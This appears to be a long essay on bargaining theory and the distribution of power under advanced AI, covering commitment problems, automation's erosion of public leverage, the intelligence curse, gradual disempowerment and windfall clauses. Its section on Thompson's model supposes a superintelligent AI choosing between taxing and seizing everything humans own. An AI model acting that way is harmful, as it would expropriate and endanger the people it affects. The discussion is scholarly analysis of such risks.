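Powell argues that a large, rapid shift in power can make the necessary promises impossible to believe. Suppose the two states are now dividing an income of 10 a year, worth 100 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. With the same odds and proportional costs as before, war this year is worth 60 to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker. But both sides know that the stronger side's chance of winning will fall from 70 percent this year to 40 percent next year.

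Next year, the rising side will be able to get 50 by fighting (60 percent of 100, minus its cost of 10). It will therefore accept no less than 50 from any deal, leaving at most 50 for the declining side. That 50 is worth 45 today. Even if the rising side hands over this year's entire income of 10, the declining side can expect no more than 55 from waiting, so it fights now to get 60.

The rising side would promise to keep paying 6.5 a year forever. That would be worth 65 to the declining side and leave 35 for the rising side, and both would be much better off than if they fought a war. But next year the rising side will be strong enough to demand more, and it cannot give up that strength in advance. Its growing power is a disadvantage this year because the declining side cannot rely on its promises.

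If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 50 percent, waiting could be worth as much as 64, and a peaceful deal would be possible. Powell shows that bargaining must break down when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus. In the original example, the rising side's expected payoff from war grows from 20 to 45 in today's terms, and that shift of 25 is larger than the surplus of 20.

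Powell acknowledges that such a large shift may seem implausible, since a declining state can often spend more on weapons to slow its decline. But war requires a shift that large only if the declining side gets the best deal the other could ever accept. If the rising side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer every year, the declining side will get only what it could win by fighting. A fall from 70 to 65 percent is then enough to cause a war in this example.

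The rising side could close the gap between 55 and 60 by borrowing 5 or more against its future income and paying that in advance. Powell mentions access to capital markets and foreign aid as ways to pay more up front. But someone must be willing to lend, and the lender will also wonder whether a much stronger borrower will repay.

A similar problem can arise between social classes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's work on coups, which Powell summarises, the poor govern and would like to buy off a rich elite by promising low taxes. The elite can easily seize power during a bad year, so the promise would also have to cover later years. But once the economy recovers and the threat of a coup has passed, the poor will want to raise taxes again. The elite expects this, so it takes power during the bad year.

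Drexler argues for restraint on the grounds that rivals could share very large gains over a long period. In Powell's model, they also have to survive the near term. A state or company that seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage is the rising side, and its rivals may prefer to act while they still can. The faster AI progresses, the less the leader can hand over before the balance shifts, and the more the deal depends on promises about what it will do afterwards. A way to enforce those promises, perhaps an AI system that both sides trust, would remove this particular reason to fight.

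### A laboratory test

In 2012, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested a simplified version of Acemoglu's (2003) model, and they reported the experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem* (2014). They recruited 160 students at a university in Argentina and anonymously paired each "ruler" with a "citizen", although the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. Each student played four paid rounds in the same role and earned $22.50 on average.

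The citizen chose how much effort to make. With no effort, the pair had 1 point in total, including the value of the citizen's leisure, and with full effort they had 2.5. The ruler could tax the citizen's income, or give up that power in return for a payment. Both could make promises first, which the computer enforced with a probability that the experimenters varied.

| Which promises were binding? | Predicted total | Actual total | Share of possible gain achieved | Rulers who gave up power |
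|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.51 | 34% | 10% |
| The ruler's, with 25% probability | 1.88 | 1.53 | 35% | 4% |
| The ruler's, with 75% probability | 2.50 | 1.96 | 64% | 3% |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 67% | 51% |

Reliable promises raised the total. Compared with the first group, it was 0.44 points higher when the ruler's promise had a 75 percent chance of being binding, and 0.50 points higher when the citizen's promise was always binding. The theory predicted that a 25 percent chance of a binding promise would also bring a large improvement, but it made almost no difference, so a weak guarantee may be little better than none.

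When no promises were binding, people cooperated more than the theory predicted. A selfish ruler would take everything, so citizens should have made no effort, but on average they made about a third of the maximum effort. In eight of the 80 paid rounds, the ruler gave up power with no guarantee of payment, and the citizens, who could have kept everything, paid 0.59 points on average. Rulers who kept power got more, averaging 0.98 points. Galiani and colleagues suggest that altruism, or a wish to reward trust, explains the payments.

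Rulers were less generous when they could break their promises. In the third group, they promised an average tax of 1.42 points, but those whose promises turned out not to be binding then set an average of 2.14.

The fourth group is the closest to a buyout of political power. The citizen could make a completely reliable offer, and the theory predicted that every ruler would accept, but only about half did. Rulers who accepted had been offered 1.19 points on average, and those who refused had been offered 0.74. Refusing made some sense, since rulers who kept power earned 1.02 on average. But citizens did much worse after a refusal, earning 0.49 rather than 1.30. Even with no risk of a broken promise, many pairs lost most of the possible gain because they could not agree on an amount.

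It is hard to know how far these results apply to real rulers. Students who regard each other as equals may be kinder and more honest than people competing for control of a country, and a broken promise cost them only a few dollars. The finding that stronger guarantees improve the outcome seems more likely to apply to rulers than the amount of goodwill the students showed without guarantees.

### Who takes part in the bargaining?

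Holcombe thinks that Acemoglu has misunderstood Coase. He argues that the Coase theorem implies that bargaining costs are the reason when people fail to put resources to their best use. It does not claim that these costs are low. In politics, few people outside a small group can bargain easily.

The United States Congress has 535 members, few enough to know one another and trade votes. Lobbyists, senior officials and the heads of large companies can join in because they have something to offer, such as campaign contributions or jobs. This group reaches deals that are efficient for its members. An ordinary voter has little reason even to find out what they have agreed, because a single vote will almost certainly not change an election's result.

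Suppose a new rule would bring a few companies and their political allies $100 million and cost 100 million people $3 each. The public would lose $300 million, so in principle it could pay the companies $200 million to drop the rule, and both sides would be better off. But nobody will spend an afternoon organising such a payment to save $3, so the companies and politicians go ahead, and their deal leaves the country as a whole $200 million poorer.

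Holcombe compares this to steel producers and their customers, who agree on a price without consulting the people who breathe the smoke. He sees two important differences. In markets, people are sometimes part of the bargaining and sometimes left out, while in politics the same people tend to bargain every time. A government's decisions also apply to everyone, whether or not they had a say.

Holcombe's criticism does not really answer Acemoglu's argument, in which citizens act as one and can negotiate with the ruler without effort or expense. Their deal fails because the ruler will not keep it. This is a separate problem from Holcombe's, and solving one may not help with the other. The AI advocates that Ammann imagines could let 100 million people find out about the $3 rule and negotiate together with almost no effort or expense. That would do much to solve Holcombe's problem, but it would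 not give a ruler any new reason to keep his promises.

Solving only Acemoglu's problem could make things worse for the public. If an AI company and a government could make binding promises to each other, they could agree on how to share the profits and control of the technology without consulting anyone else. Both would gain from the deal, and neither would need to set anything aside for people outside it. Holcombe points out that policies made by elites often benefit the public too. But when their interests conflict, elites have a reason to include the public only if excluding it would hurt the elites.

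## What can ordinary people bargain with if their labour is no longer needed?

Elites have usually had to take account of the public because they needed its work, its taxes and its soldiers. The fifth assumption of the hopeful argument is that the weaker side will still have something to offer or withhold when machines can supply most of these. The spread of the vote since the early nineteenth century is a well-studied case of people turning such leverage into a lasting share of power.

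### Why elites extended the vote

Before 1832, about 12 percent of adult men in Britain could vote. Reforms raised the figure to 17 percent in 1832, 33 percent in 1867 and about 55 percent in 1884, and by 1928 practically all adults had the vote. Each time, a Parliament elected by only part of the country chose to extend the vote to more people.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. An elite that fears a revolt could pay the poor not to revolt. But people can organise a revolt only occasionally, and once the danger has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying. Extending the vote solves this commitment problem because it changes who sets future taxes.

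Suppose a revolt would be worth 60 to the poor after allowing for its risks. They can revolt in one year out of ten on average, and the elite will pay them 20 in such a year and nothing in any other. When they can revolt, that year's payment and the later ones they can expect are together worth 38 at a discount factor of 0.9, so they revolt. If they had the vote and used it to secure just 7 every year, that would be worth 70, and they would have no reason to revolt.

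Britain's first reform fits this account well. After the House of Lords rejected the reform bill in October 1831, crowds rioted in Bristol, Nottingham and Derby, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, argued that reform was the way to avoid revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson also point out that unprecedented redistribution followed the wider franchise, which they think helps to explain why inequality in many Western countries rose during industrialisation and later fell. The timing is suggestive, but these countries were also growing richer and might have spent more on the poor anyway.

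An elite might also share the vote without feeling threatened. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a small electorate encourages politicians to buy votes with personal favours, while a large one makes them offer programmes that benefit everyone. For example, with 100 voters and a public budget of 1,000, a candidate can win by promising 51 voters about 19.6 each, which beats a sewer system worth 12 to everybody. With 1,000 voters, the candidate needs 501 and can promise only about 2 each, so it is better to offer the sewers. The original voters now get 12 each instead of an average of 10. If they can't tell in advance who will receive the favours, they gain by sharing the vote.

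Lizzeri and Persico think public spending in nineteenth-century Britain fits their explanation, while other historians emphasise the advantage the governing party expected over its rivals. All these motives could have influenced the same vote. The sewer argument is more encouraging for an automated future, because a rich family needs clean water whether people or machines do the work. But it applies only to things the rich cannot buy for themselves alone, so it does not extend to an income for everyone.

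### When production no longer needs people

In the simplified version of Acemoglu's model, a ruler who seizes everything gets one year's output and nothing afterwards, because people stop producing. He may therefore settle for a modest tax. Automation weakens this reason for restraint, and a small change to the model shows by how much.

Let *a* be the share of output that would be lost if people stopped cooperating. After a seizure, the ruler, or whoever owns the machines, still gets (1 − *a*)Y every year. Keeping the deal is worth T / (1 − δ) as before, where T is now the owner's yearly share of output, and seizing everything is worth

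Y + δ(1 − *a*)Y / (1 − δ)

The owner therefore keeps the deal only if

T ≥ (1 − δ*a*)Y

This leaves at most δ*a*Y for everyone else. The table shows what that means when output is 100 and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Output lost if people stop cooperating | Least the owner will accept | Most that others can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 55 | 45 |
| 10% | 91 | 9 |
| 1% | 99.1 | 0.9 |
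| 0% | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, the owner can seize everything and go on producing as before. However patient the owner is, seizing everything then brings more than accepting any smaller promised share. Nash's rule gives a similar result, since people who add nothing to output bring no surplus to divide.

Partial automation is much less bleak if output grows fast enough. If output rises a hundredfold while *a* falls from 100 percent to 1 percent, the others can still receive 90, as they could at the start, so they can keep their standard of living even though their share of output collapses. Once *a* reaches zero, growth no longer protects them.

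A few hundred technicians who keep the power stations running might do a tiny fraction of the work, yet a strike by them could stop everything, so *a* should not be read as the proportion of work that people do. The technicians would have great leverage until somebody automated their jobs, and the owner would have an unusually strong reason to automate those first. They might also use their position to bargain only for themselves.

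An owner who no longer needs people may still hold back from seizing everything for fear of retaliation. If the machines produce 100 a year whatever happens and a deal leaves 5 of that for others, an owner who values each extra unit equally will keep the deal when an attempted seizure has more than a 5 percent chance of costing them everything. In general, the chance of failure only has to exceed the share that others receive. This helps Alexander's case, because even a weak threat could protect the 1 percent share that he thinks would be enough after hundredfold growth.

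Law can provide the same protection if courts and police are able to punish the owner. Otherwise, people have to rely on the owner's internal restraint, such as a conscience or a sincere belief in the rules. Bargaining theory is little help in predicting how much such restraint to expect.

### The intelligence curse

Oil already gives some governments an income that barely depends on their citizens. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could do the same for governments and companies everywhere. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt.

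A government that depends on taxes from its citizens has reason to build schools and run honest courts, because these make citizens more productive. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would earn nothing from that spending. Parents might still prefer human teachers for their children, but as Drago and Laine point out, that preference would not give anyone with money a reason to fund the schools.

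The Democratic Republic of the Congo has minerals in the ground worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Years of war partly explain this. Drago and Laine blame such outcomes largely on incentives, since a government that can sell minerals only needs to pay to mine them and get them to port. They suggest watching government budgets for signs of the same problem elsewhere. In 2022, taxes on companies provided an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, while oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's revenue.

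They expect the curse of AI to be stronger than that of oil. Oil runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. Oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers, but AI and robots might eventually replace all of them.

The comparison with oil is weaker on competition, because an AI company has to keep improving or lose its customers, whereas an oil field stays useful even if somebody finds a better one. Competition could pass much of the gain on to buyers through lower prices, but that would not help people with no income.

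### Gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine mostly describe powerful people who stop needing everyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think the powerful could lose control too. Ammann, whose essay makes the case for bargaining with AI's help, is a co-author.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with how much society's institutions depend on human participation. Labour has received about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy. Governments rely on citizens for taxes, and on officials and judges who use discretion when they apply the law. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to shoot or can stand aside while others overthrow him. They argue that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that we easily overlook it because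 we have never lived without it.

Competition would remove ordinary people's bargaining power step by step. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a government that keeps human administrators and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Many of the steps would look like improvements, with less petty corruption and better public services. The companies that gain from them could then use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of replacing more people with AI.

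Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich by owning capital or receiving government payments while losing their influence over the economy's direction. In their worse scenario, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable even though the economy is growing fast.

This complicates bargaining, which needs someone who can agree to a deal and carry it out. An owner might sincerely promise to keep humans in charge of a company and still go out of business. Such a promise would have to bind all the major competitors at once, as the ozone treaty did.

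*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a related one, objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Recent progress makes that assumption easier to accept. It seems less certain that voters and governments would allow each step while they could still stop it.

### Oil states that shared their wealth

Some oil states are generous to their citizens, so governments don't always neglect citizens they don't depend on for income. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, reports that resource-rich countries grew more slowly than others on average over four decades, but results varied widely. Nigeria and Venezuela did badly, while Norway and Botswana prospered.

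Norway's public wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income, holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. The OECD's *To Benefit from Plenty* credits Norway's success to its policies and institutions. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service and a free press when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with strong democracies largely avoided this.

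Norway therefore shows that voters can keep control of a large income that their work did not produce. But it is only a partial test, because the country never stopped needing its people. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue, so the government must raise most of its money elsewhere, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and oil platforms.

Oman is a more surprising case, because its people had no vote to protect them. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares it with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and a single autocrat ruled each. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most of its people remained extremely poor.

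Oman's rulers did not share their oil wealth at first. Sultan Said, who was in power when the country struck oil in the 1960s, spent 75 percent of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people". Meanwhile, a regional uprising grew into a movement to overthrow the government, and by 1970 rebels were attacking towns in the north. That July, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

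Qaboos believed that developing the country would prevent a revolution. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. He also kept increasing military spending, since oil could pay for both. By 1976, the government had defeated the rebels.

Eibl and Hertog compared oil states around the world to see whether this country was unusual. In those that faced a mass movement trying to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than in oil states without such a threat. Results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because better schools do little to satisfy people who want their own state.

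People can have leverage over a ruler who does not need their labour if they are able to remove him. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with advanced AI, because it could detect plots early and use drones against an uprising, and a ruler who had bought off his opponents could return to repression later. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last longer, because cutting them gives opponents a cause to unite around. But this deterrent would also weaken if the government no longer had to worry about opponents.

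A token payment may not keep the peace either. Cordella and Onder (2020) find in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that sharing a large part of an oil windfall can prevent conflict, but sharing a small part can trigger it. A likely reason is that a little money helps people organise and buy weapons without giving them much to lose. An owner who fears revolt would then have to choose between sharing a lot and sharing nothing.

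### Do rights outlast usefulness?

People keep their property and their vote when they stop working. A retired teacher can still own a house, collect a pension and help vote out a government. If AI makes shares and land far more valuable, anyone who owns some will benefit without having to bargain.

Japan's samurai kept their stipends through more than two centuries of peace, although the country had little use for so many warriors. They then lost them within a decade of a new government taking power. Established rights can last a very long time when those in power accept the existing order, but they offer much less protection against new rulers who need the money and can defeat anyone who objects.

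Property also protects only those who have it, and many people own little besides their ability to work. For them, the vote matters more. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue while politicians increasingly left AI systems to write and interpret laws. The danger is real, but a government that still has to win elections has more reason to pay its citizens an income than one that does not.

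It is also encouraging that rich countries already support many people who produce nothing for the market, including children, pensioners and people too ill to work. Some of this support is a form of exchange, since today's children will pay tax later and workers who fund other people's pensions expect to receive one themselves. But most countries also care for people who have never worked and never will, so usefulness cannot fully explain the support.

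Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries: moral and political ideas changed, wealth and technology grew, and states benefited from having an educated, free population. AI would remove the third reason, greatly strengthen the second and have an uncertain effect on the first. Their prediction that governments will stop investing in people therefore depends on the third reason having mattered most.

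The main problem with using today's support for people who cannot work as a guide is that they live among people who can. Their relatives pay taxes, vote, serve in the police and would be furious if the state abandoned them. Nobody has seen how generous a society would be if almost everyone depended on a small group of owners.

### Do owners need customers?

If companies replace all their workers, nobody may be able to afford their products, so it seems owners should want ordinary people to have money. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) tests this idea in a model where a small group of owners controls policy.

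Consumers in the model buy the most basic goods first and continue until their money runs out. A different "oligarch" owns the modern technology for making each good. AI replaces the skilled workers these technologies once required, so the middle class disappears and everyone earns the same unskilled wage. The oligarchs can tax their own profits to fund a basic income.

Suppose the wage is 100, each good sells for 10 and the unskilled labour to make it costs 5. With no tax, each person can buy 10 goods, and the owners of those goods make a profit of 5 on each sale. The owner of the twelfth good sells nothing. A tax of one-third on profits would give each person an extra 20, enough to buy 12 goods. The twelfth owner would then be better off, making 3.33 after tax on each sale.

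The owners of the first ten goods would lose from the tax. They were already selling to everyone, so it cuts their profit from 5 to 3.33 each. The total profit of all owners falls from 50 to 40, because they hand out 20 and get back only 10 in profit on the extra sales.

Who benefits from redistribution therefore depends on which owner has power. If the twelfth owner decides, people get a basic income. If the government cannot collect a high enough tax, an owner of that kind may prefer to block AI and keep the middle class in work. But if owners compete for influence over policy by spending money, the makers of basic goods outbid the others because they have more to lose than the others have to gain, and redistribution falls to zero.

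Saint-Paul finds one exception. If owners value staying in business for its own sake as well as the profit, those whose companies would close may be willing to pay enough to have AI blocked. This would preserve the middle class, but it would give up the technology's gains instead of sharing them.

These results also depend on the wage of 100. If AI did the unskilled work as well, people in the model would have nothing to spend, so there would be no profits to tax and no basic income. Outside the model, owners could still make things for themselves and trade with one another. Drago and Laine suggest they might colonise Mars, excavate the oceans or pursue their own pleasure. An owner who wanted a spacecraft would do better to build it directly than to give people money and hope to earn part of it back. The need for customers can therefore give some owners a reason to share only while automation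 is incomplete.

### Could people withhold what they have not yet made?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that people might get reasonable treatment even from a superintelligent AI that cared nothing about them, because nobody can steal goods that do not exist. In his example, the AI wants zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or take it.

If governments can punish theft severely enough, the AI will buy instead of stealing. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move to a rival's territory if the local AI takes too much, which gives the local AI a reason to take less. Even when people have nowhere to go, a patient AI will tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything will stop mining.

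Suppose an AI can get 100 this year and 10 a year afterwards by taking everything, or 40 every year by levying a tax. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking everything is worth 190 and the tax is worth 400, so the AI chooses the tax.

In Thompson's hardest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery and values the zinc more than whatever it could do by ignoring people.

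Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But all of his protections except punishment depend on people's future output being valuable to the AI. If it could take everything this year and still get 90 a year afterwards from its own mines, theft would be worth 910 to it, while the tax would still be worth only 400. If theft did not reduce later output, the AI would never choose the tax, however patient it was. People could still threaten to stop mining or to leave, but the AI would lose nothing if they did.

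One argument that human work would keep its value is that even an AI better than people at everything might leave mining to them and use its own computing power for harder problems. Economists call this comparative advantage. Both sides can often gain from such trade, but it does not guarantee people a wage they can live on. If running a robot costs $1 a day, nobody will pay a person much more than $1 to do the same job. The AI could also build more computers and robots instead of rationing the ones it has, and it might compete with people for the land they need to grow food.

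Withholding production also requires people to act together. A miner might secretly produce more than the others, hoping to sell the extra before the AI notices. If enough miners did this, theft would become worthwhile again. Thompson's model avoids this problem by treating humanity as a single player.

He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, as in Coase's examples, and that they would be willing to pay more to stop worse harm. But an AI that wants nothing people have would not accept any payment they could make.

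The same reasoning applies to a human owner of automated factories. Strikes and boycotts work as long as the owner would miss what people withhold, and they can work very well when only a few essential jobs are left.

### Which kinds of leverage would survive?

Ordinary people's bargaining power depends heavily on whether AI also takes over the work of soldiers, police and officials. If machines did all the farming and manufacturing but people still staffed the army and the courts, ordinary people would keep the power to punish even though they had lost the power to strike. In the table, "full automation" means machines do both kinds of work.

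| Source of leverage | Under partial automation | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to work or produce | Strong in jobs that machines cannot yet do | None |
| Spending as customers | Matters to some owners | None, if owners can supply themselves |
| Refusal by soldiers and officials | Strong while the state needs them | None, unless the machines themselves refuse unlawful orders |
| Revolt | Possible, but harder as surveillance improves | Very weak against automated forces |
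| Votes and property | Strong where courts and governments respect them | Survive only if something can still enforce them |
| Owners' goodwill | Varies from owner to owner | Varies from owner to owner |

Rivalry among the powerful could preserve some leverage for ordinary people even if their labour is no longer needed. Owners who fear one another might support courts and elections to protect themselves, and ordinary people could benefit from the same rules. This would end if one owner gained a decisive strategic advantage.

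The best time for people to use their labour as leverage is therefore before they lose it. Higher wages would be a poor demand, since wages end with the job. Shares in the companies, or a constitutional right to part of their income, could last longer, just as the vote in Britain outlasted the threat of revolt that helped to win it. But Britain's new voters remained useful as workers, taxpayers and soldiers for generations, which gave later governments good reason not to take the vote away. Rights won just before full automation would lack that support, so people would also need to keep control of whatever enforces them.

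## Can a deal be struck before anyone knows who will win?

Like workers, governments and companies may lose their bargaining power. One that keeps pace with its rivals today would have little to offer or threaten if a rival gained a decisive strategic advantage. While nobody knows who will win, each has a reason to insure against losing, so they could all gain from a deal. Once one of them has won, it would have little reason to agree, just as an insurer has no reason to sell a policy on a house that lightning has already struck.

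### Ten thousand units or one

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the United States and China. In its example, each country controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each country values its resources at their logarithm, this time to base 10, so every tenfold increase is worth one point.

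Winning is then worth 4 points and losing 0, so the gamble is worth 2 points on average, the same as having 100 units for certain. Each side should therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100, and an even split would give each 5,000. Giving both sides their minimum of 100 leaves a surplus of 9,800.

The size of this surplus depends on how much each side fears losing. If both sides valued each additional unit as much as the last, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 units to each, and an even split would add only what they saved by avoiding conflict. The surplus is also large only if losing is disastrous. If the winner got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, each side would value the gamble at 3,000 even with logarithmic utility, and the surplus would shrink to 4,000.

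Both sides will accept an even split if each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning. An equal share, 5,000 units, is worth about 3.7 points, and a side whose chance of winning is *p* can expect 4*p* points from competing. It therefore prefers the even split until its chance reaches about 92 percent, close to the figure from Drexler's model. Above that, it wants more than half.

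| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the other side will accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Waiting for more information therefore destroys part of the gain. Suppose the odds are even today, but by next year one side will have a 90 percent chance of winning. Whichever side it is, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016. Now suppose one side already has an 80 percent chance, and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90 percent. The surplus would rise at 70 percent, but the average of the two outcomes is about 7,685, less than today's 8,409. Forethought proves that the surplus shrinks on average from any starting odds, as long as both sides have already accounted for everything they know.

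The trailing side has more reason to settle early. If the two always divided the surplus equally, the leader could do better by holding out. The trailing side can remove this incentive to wait by offering the leader a larger share now, since an early deal leaves more to divide.

All this assumes that the two agree on the odds. If each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 1,585 units, and they can still reach a deal. If each thinks it has a 95 percent chance, their minimum demands add up to more than 12,600 units, but there are only 10,000 to divide. Overconfidence can prevent a deal even if each side actually has a 50 percent chance, much as it can cause a war in Fearon's account.

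People can also insure one another against uncertainty about the size of the gains. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob each have an even chance of getting 100 units if the economy booms or 10 if it doesn't. Bob dislikes risk, while Annie doesn't mind it. If Bob gives Annie 30 units in a boom and she gives him 8 otherwise, her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls to 44, but he has more in the bad case, so the deal is as good to him as a certain 35.5 units, compared with 31.6 without it.

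A worker whom AI might replace faces a different danger, because the boom itself could take away their income. To help them, insurance would have to pay out when AI succeeds.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause would come close to such a deal. Under it, a company would commit in advance to give away part of any extremely large future profits from AI. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest treating annual profits as a windfall once they exceed about 1 percent of the world's total output. Their illustrative scale works like income tax brackets.

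| Profits as a share of world output | Donation due on profits within this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $268 trillion in 2060 and one company makes a profit of $5 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest. That totals $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profits. Even a company whose profits equalled a tenth of world output would keep about 82 percent of them. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of world output and would have owed nothing.

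The small payments below the 1 percent threshold are meant to strengthen the clause legally, because a company that has been paying for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The people who distribute the money would also gain experience while the sums were still modest.

The clause would legally be a contract between the company and a body that distributes the donations. Directors of an American company must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, which seems to rule out giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company makes it. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the expected cost in 2019 is about $650 million, roughly 60 percent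 more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

They compare this with the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

A company should be asked early, because the clause costs it more as payment becomes more likely and closer. By the same arithmetic, a 50 percent chance of owing the $488 billion every year from next year onwards would raise the cost from $650 million to about $2.2 trillion.

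A company might also sign because it fears something worse. Union Minière made huge profits from mining uranium for the atomic bomb, and it worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946, it offered the government of the Belgian Congo a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

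O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause could handicap the companies that sign it, because investors may prefer a competitor that has promised nothing. A company might also move profits to a subsidiary, although the contract could prevent this by counting the profits of the whole group. Their most serious worry is that a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to bribe officials, threaten judges or defeat any legal challenge.

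A deal struck in advance may be hard to enforce. *The windfall clause has a remedies problem* questions whether English courts would award adequate damages if a company broke its promise to share its windfall. If the contract fixed the damages in advance, judges might treat that term as an unlawful penalty. The contract could instead let a panel of experts set the amount, but the company might insist on appointing people who doubt that AI can produce a windfall.

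### When would companies gain by signing?

Insurance against losing could also make companies compete more safely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it will avoid disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so close competitors are tempted to cut it.

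Winning safely is worth 1 to a company, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. In the main example, a rival's safe win is worth 0.5 to a company. With two companies and no clause, the model's formulas give a 23 percent risk of disaster and an average payoff of 0.58 for each company.

If both pledge the entire prize to good causes, neither gains by coming first, so neither has a reason to cut safety and the risk falls to zero. Each company then gets only the satisfaction of seeing the money go to good causes, and signing is worthwhile if it values that at more than 0.58. With ten companies, the risk without a clause rises to 65 percent and the average payoff falls to 0.19, so a company would gain by signing even if it cared fairly little about the causes.

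Bova and colleagues find these results encouraging, since companies have the most to gain from a clause when the race is most dangerous. But the requirement for two companies is demanding, because shareholders would have to think that giving away the whole prize was more than half as good as keeping it.

A clause can also work after a leader has emerged. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and values donated money half as much as money it keeps. If everyone pledges two-thirds of the prize, rivals have less to gain by overtaking the leader, so the leader can choose to be completely safe. Its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.67. However, a leader so far ahead that it could win safely without a clause would be worse off signing, unless it valued donations as highly as its own profits.

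The results rest on strong assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody can gain an advantage by staying out. No company can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and a disaster hurts all of them equally. Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays. They show that companies would usually not want to abandon the clause during the race, because it protects them from one another. Once the race has ended safely, the winner no longer needs that protection. In the last example, it could raise its payoff from 0.67 to 1 by keeping the money.

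### What has happened to advance promises?

No company appears to have adopted a windfall clause. In *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, AABoyles (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether one would do so by January 2025, and none did.

OpenAI came closest to such a deal. It began as a nonprofit, and when it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Any returns above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

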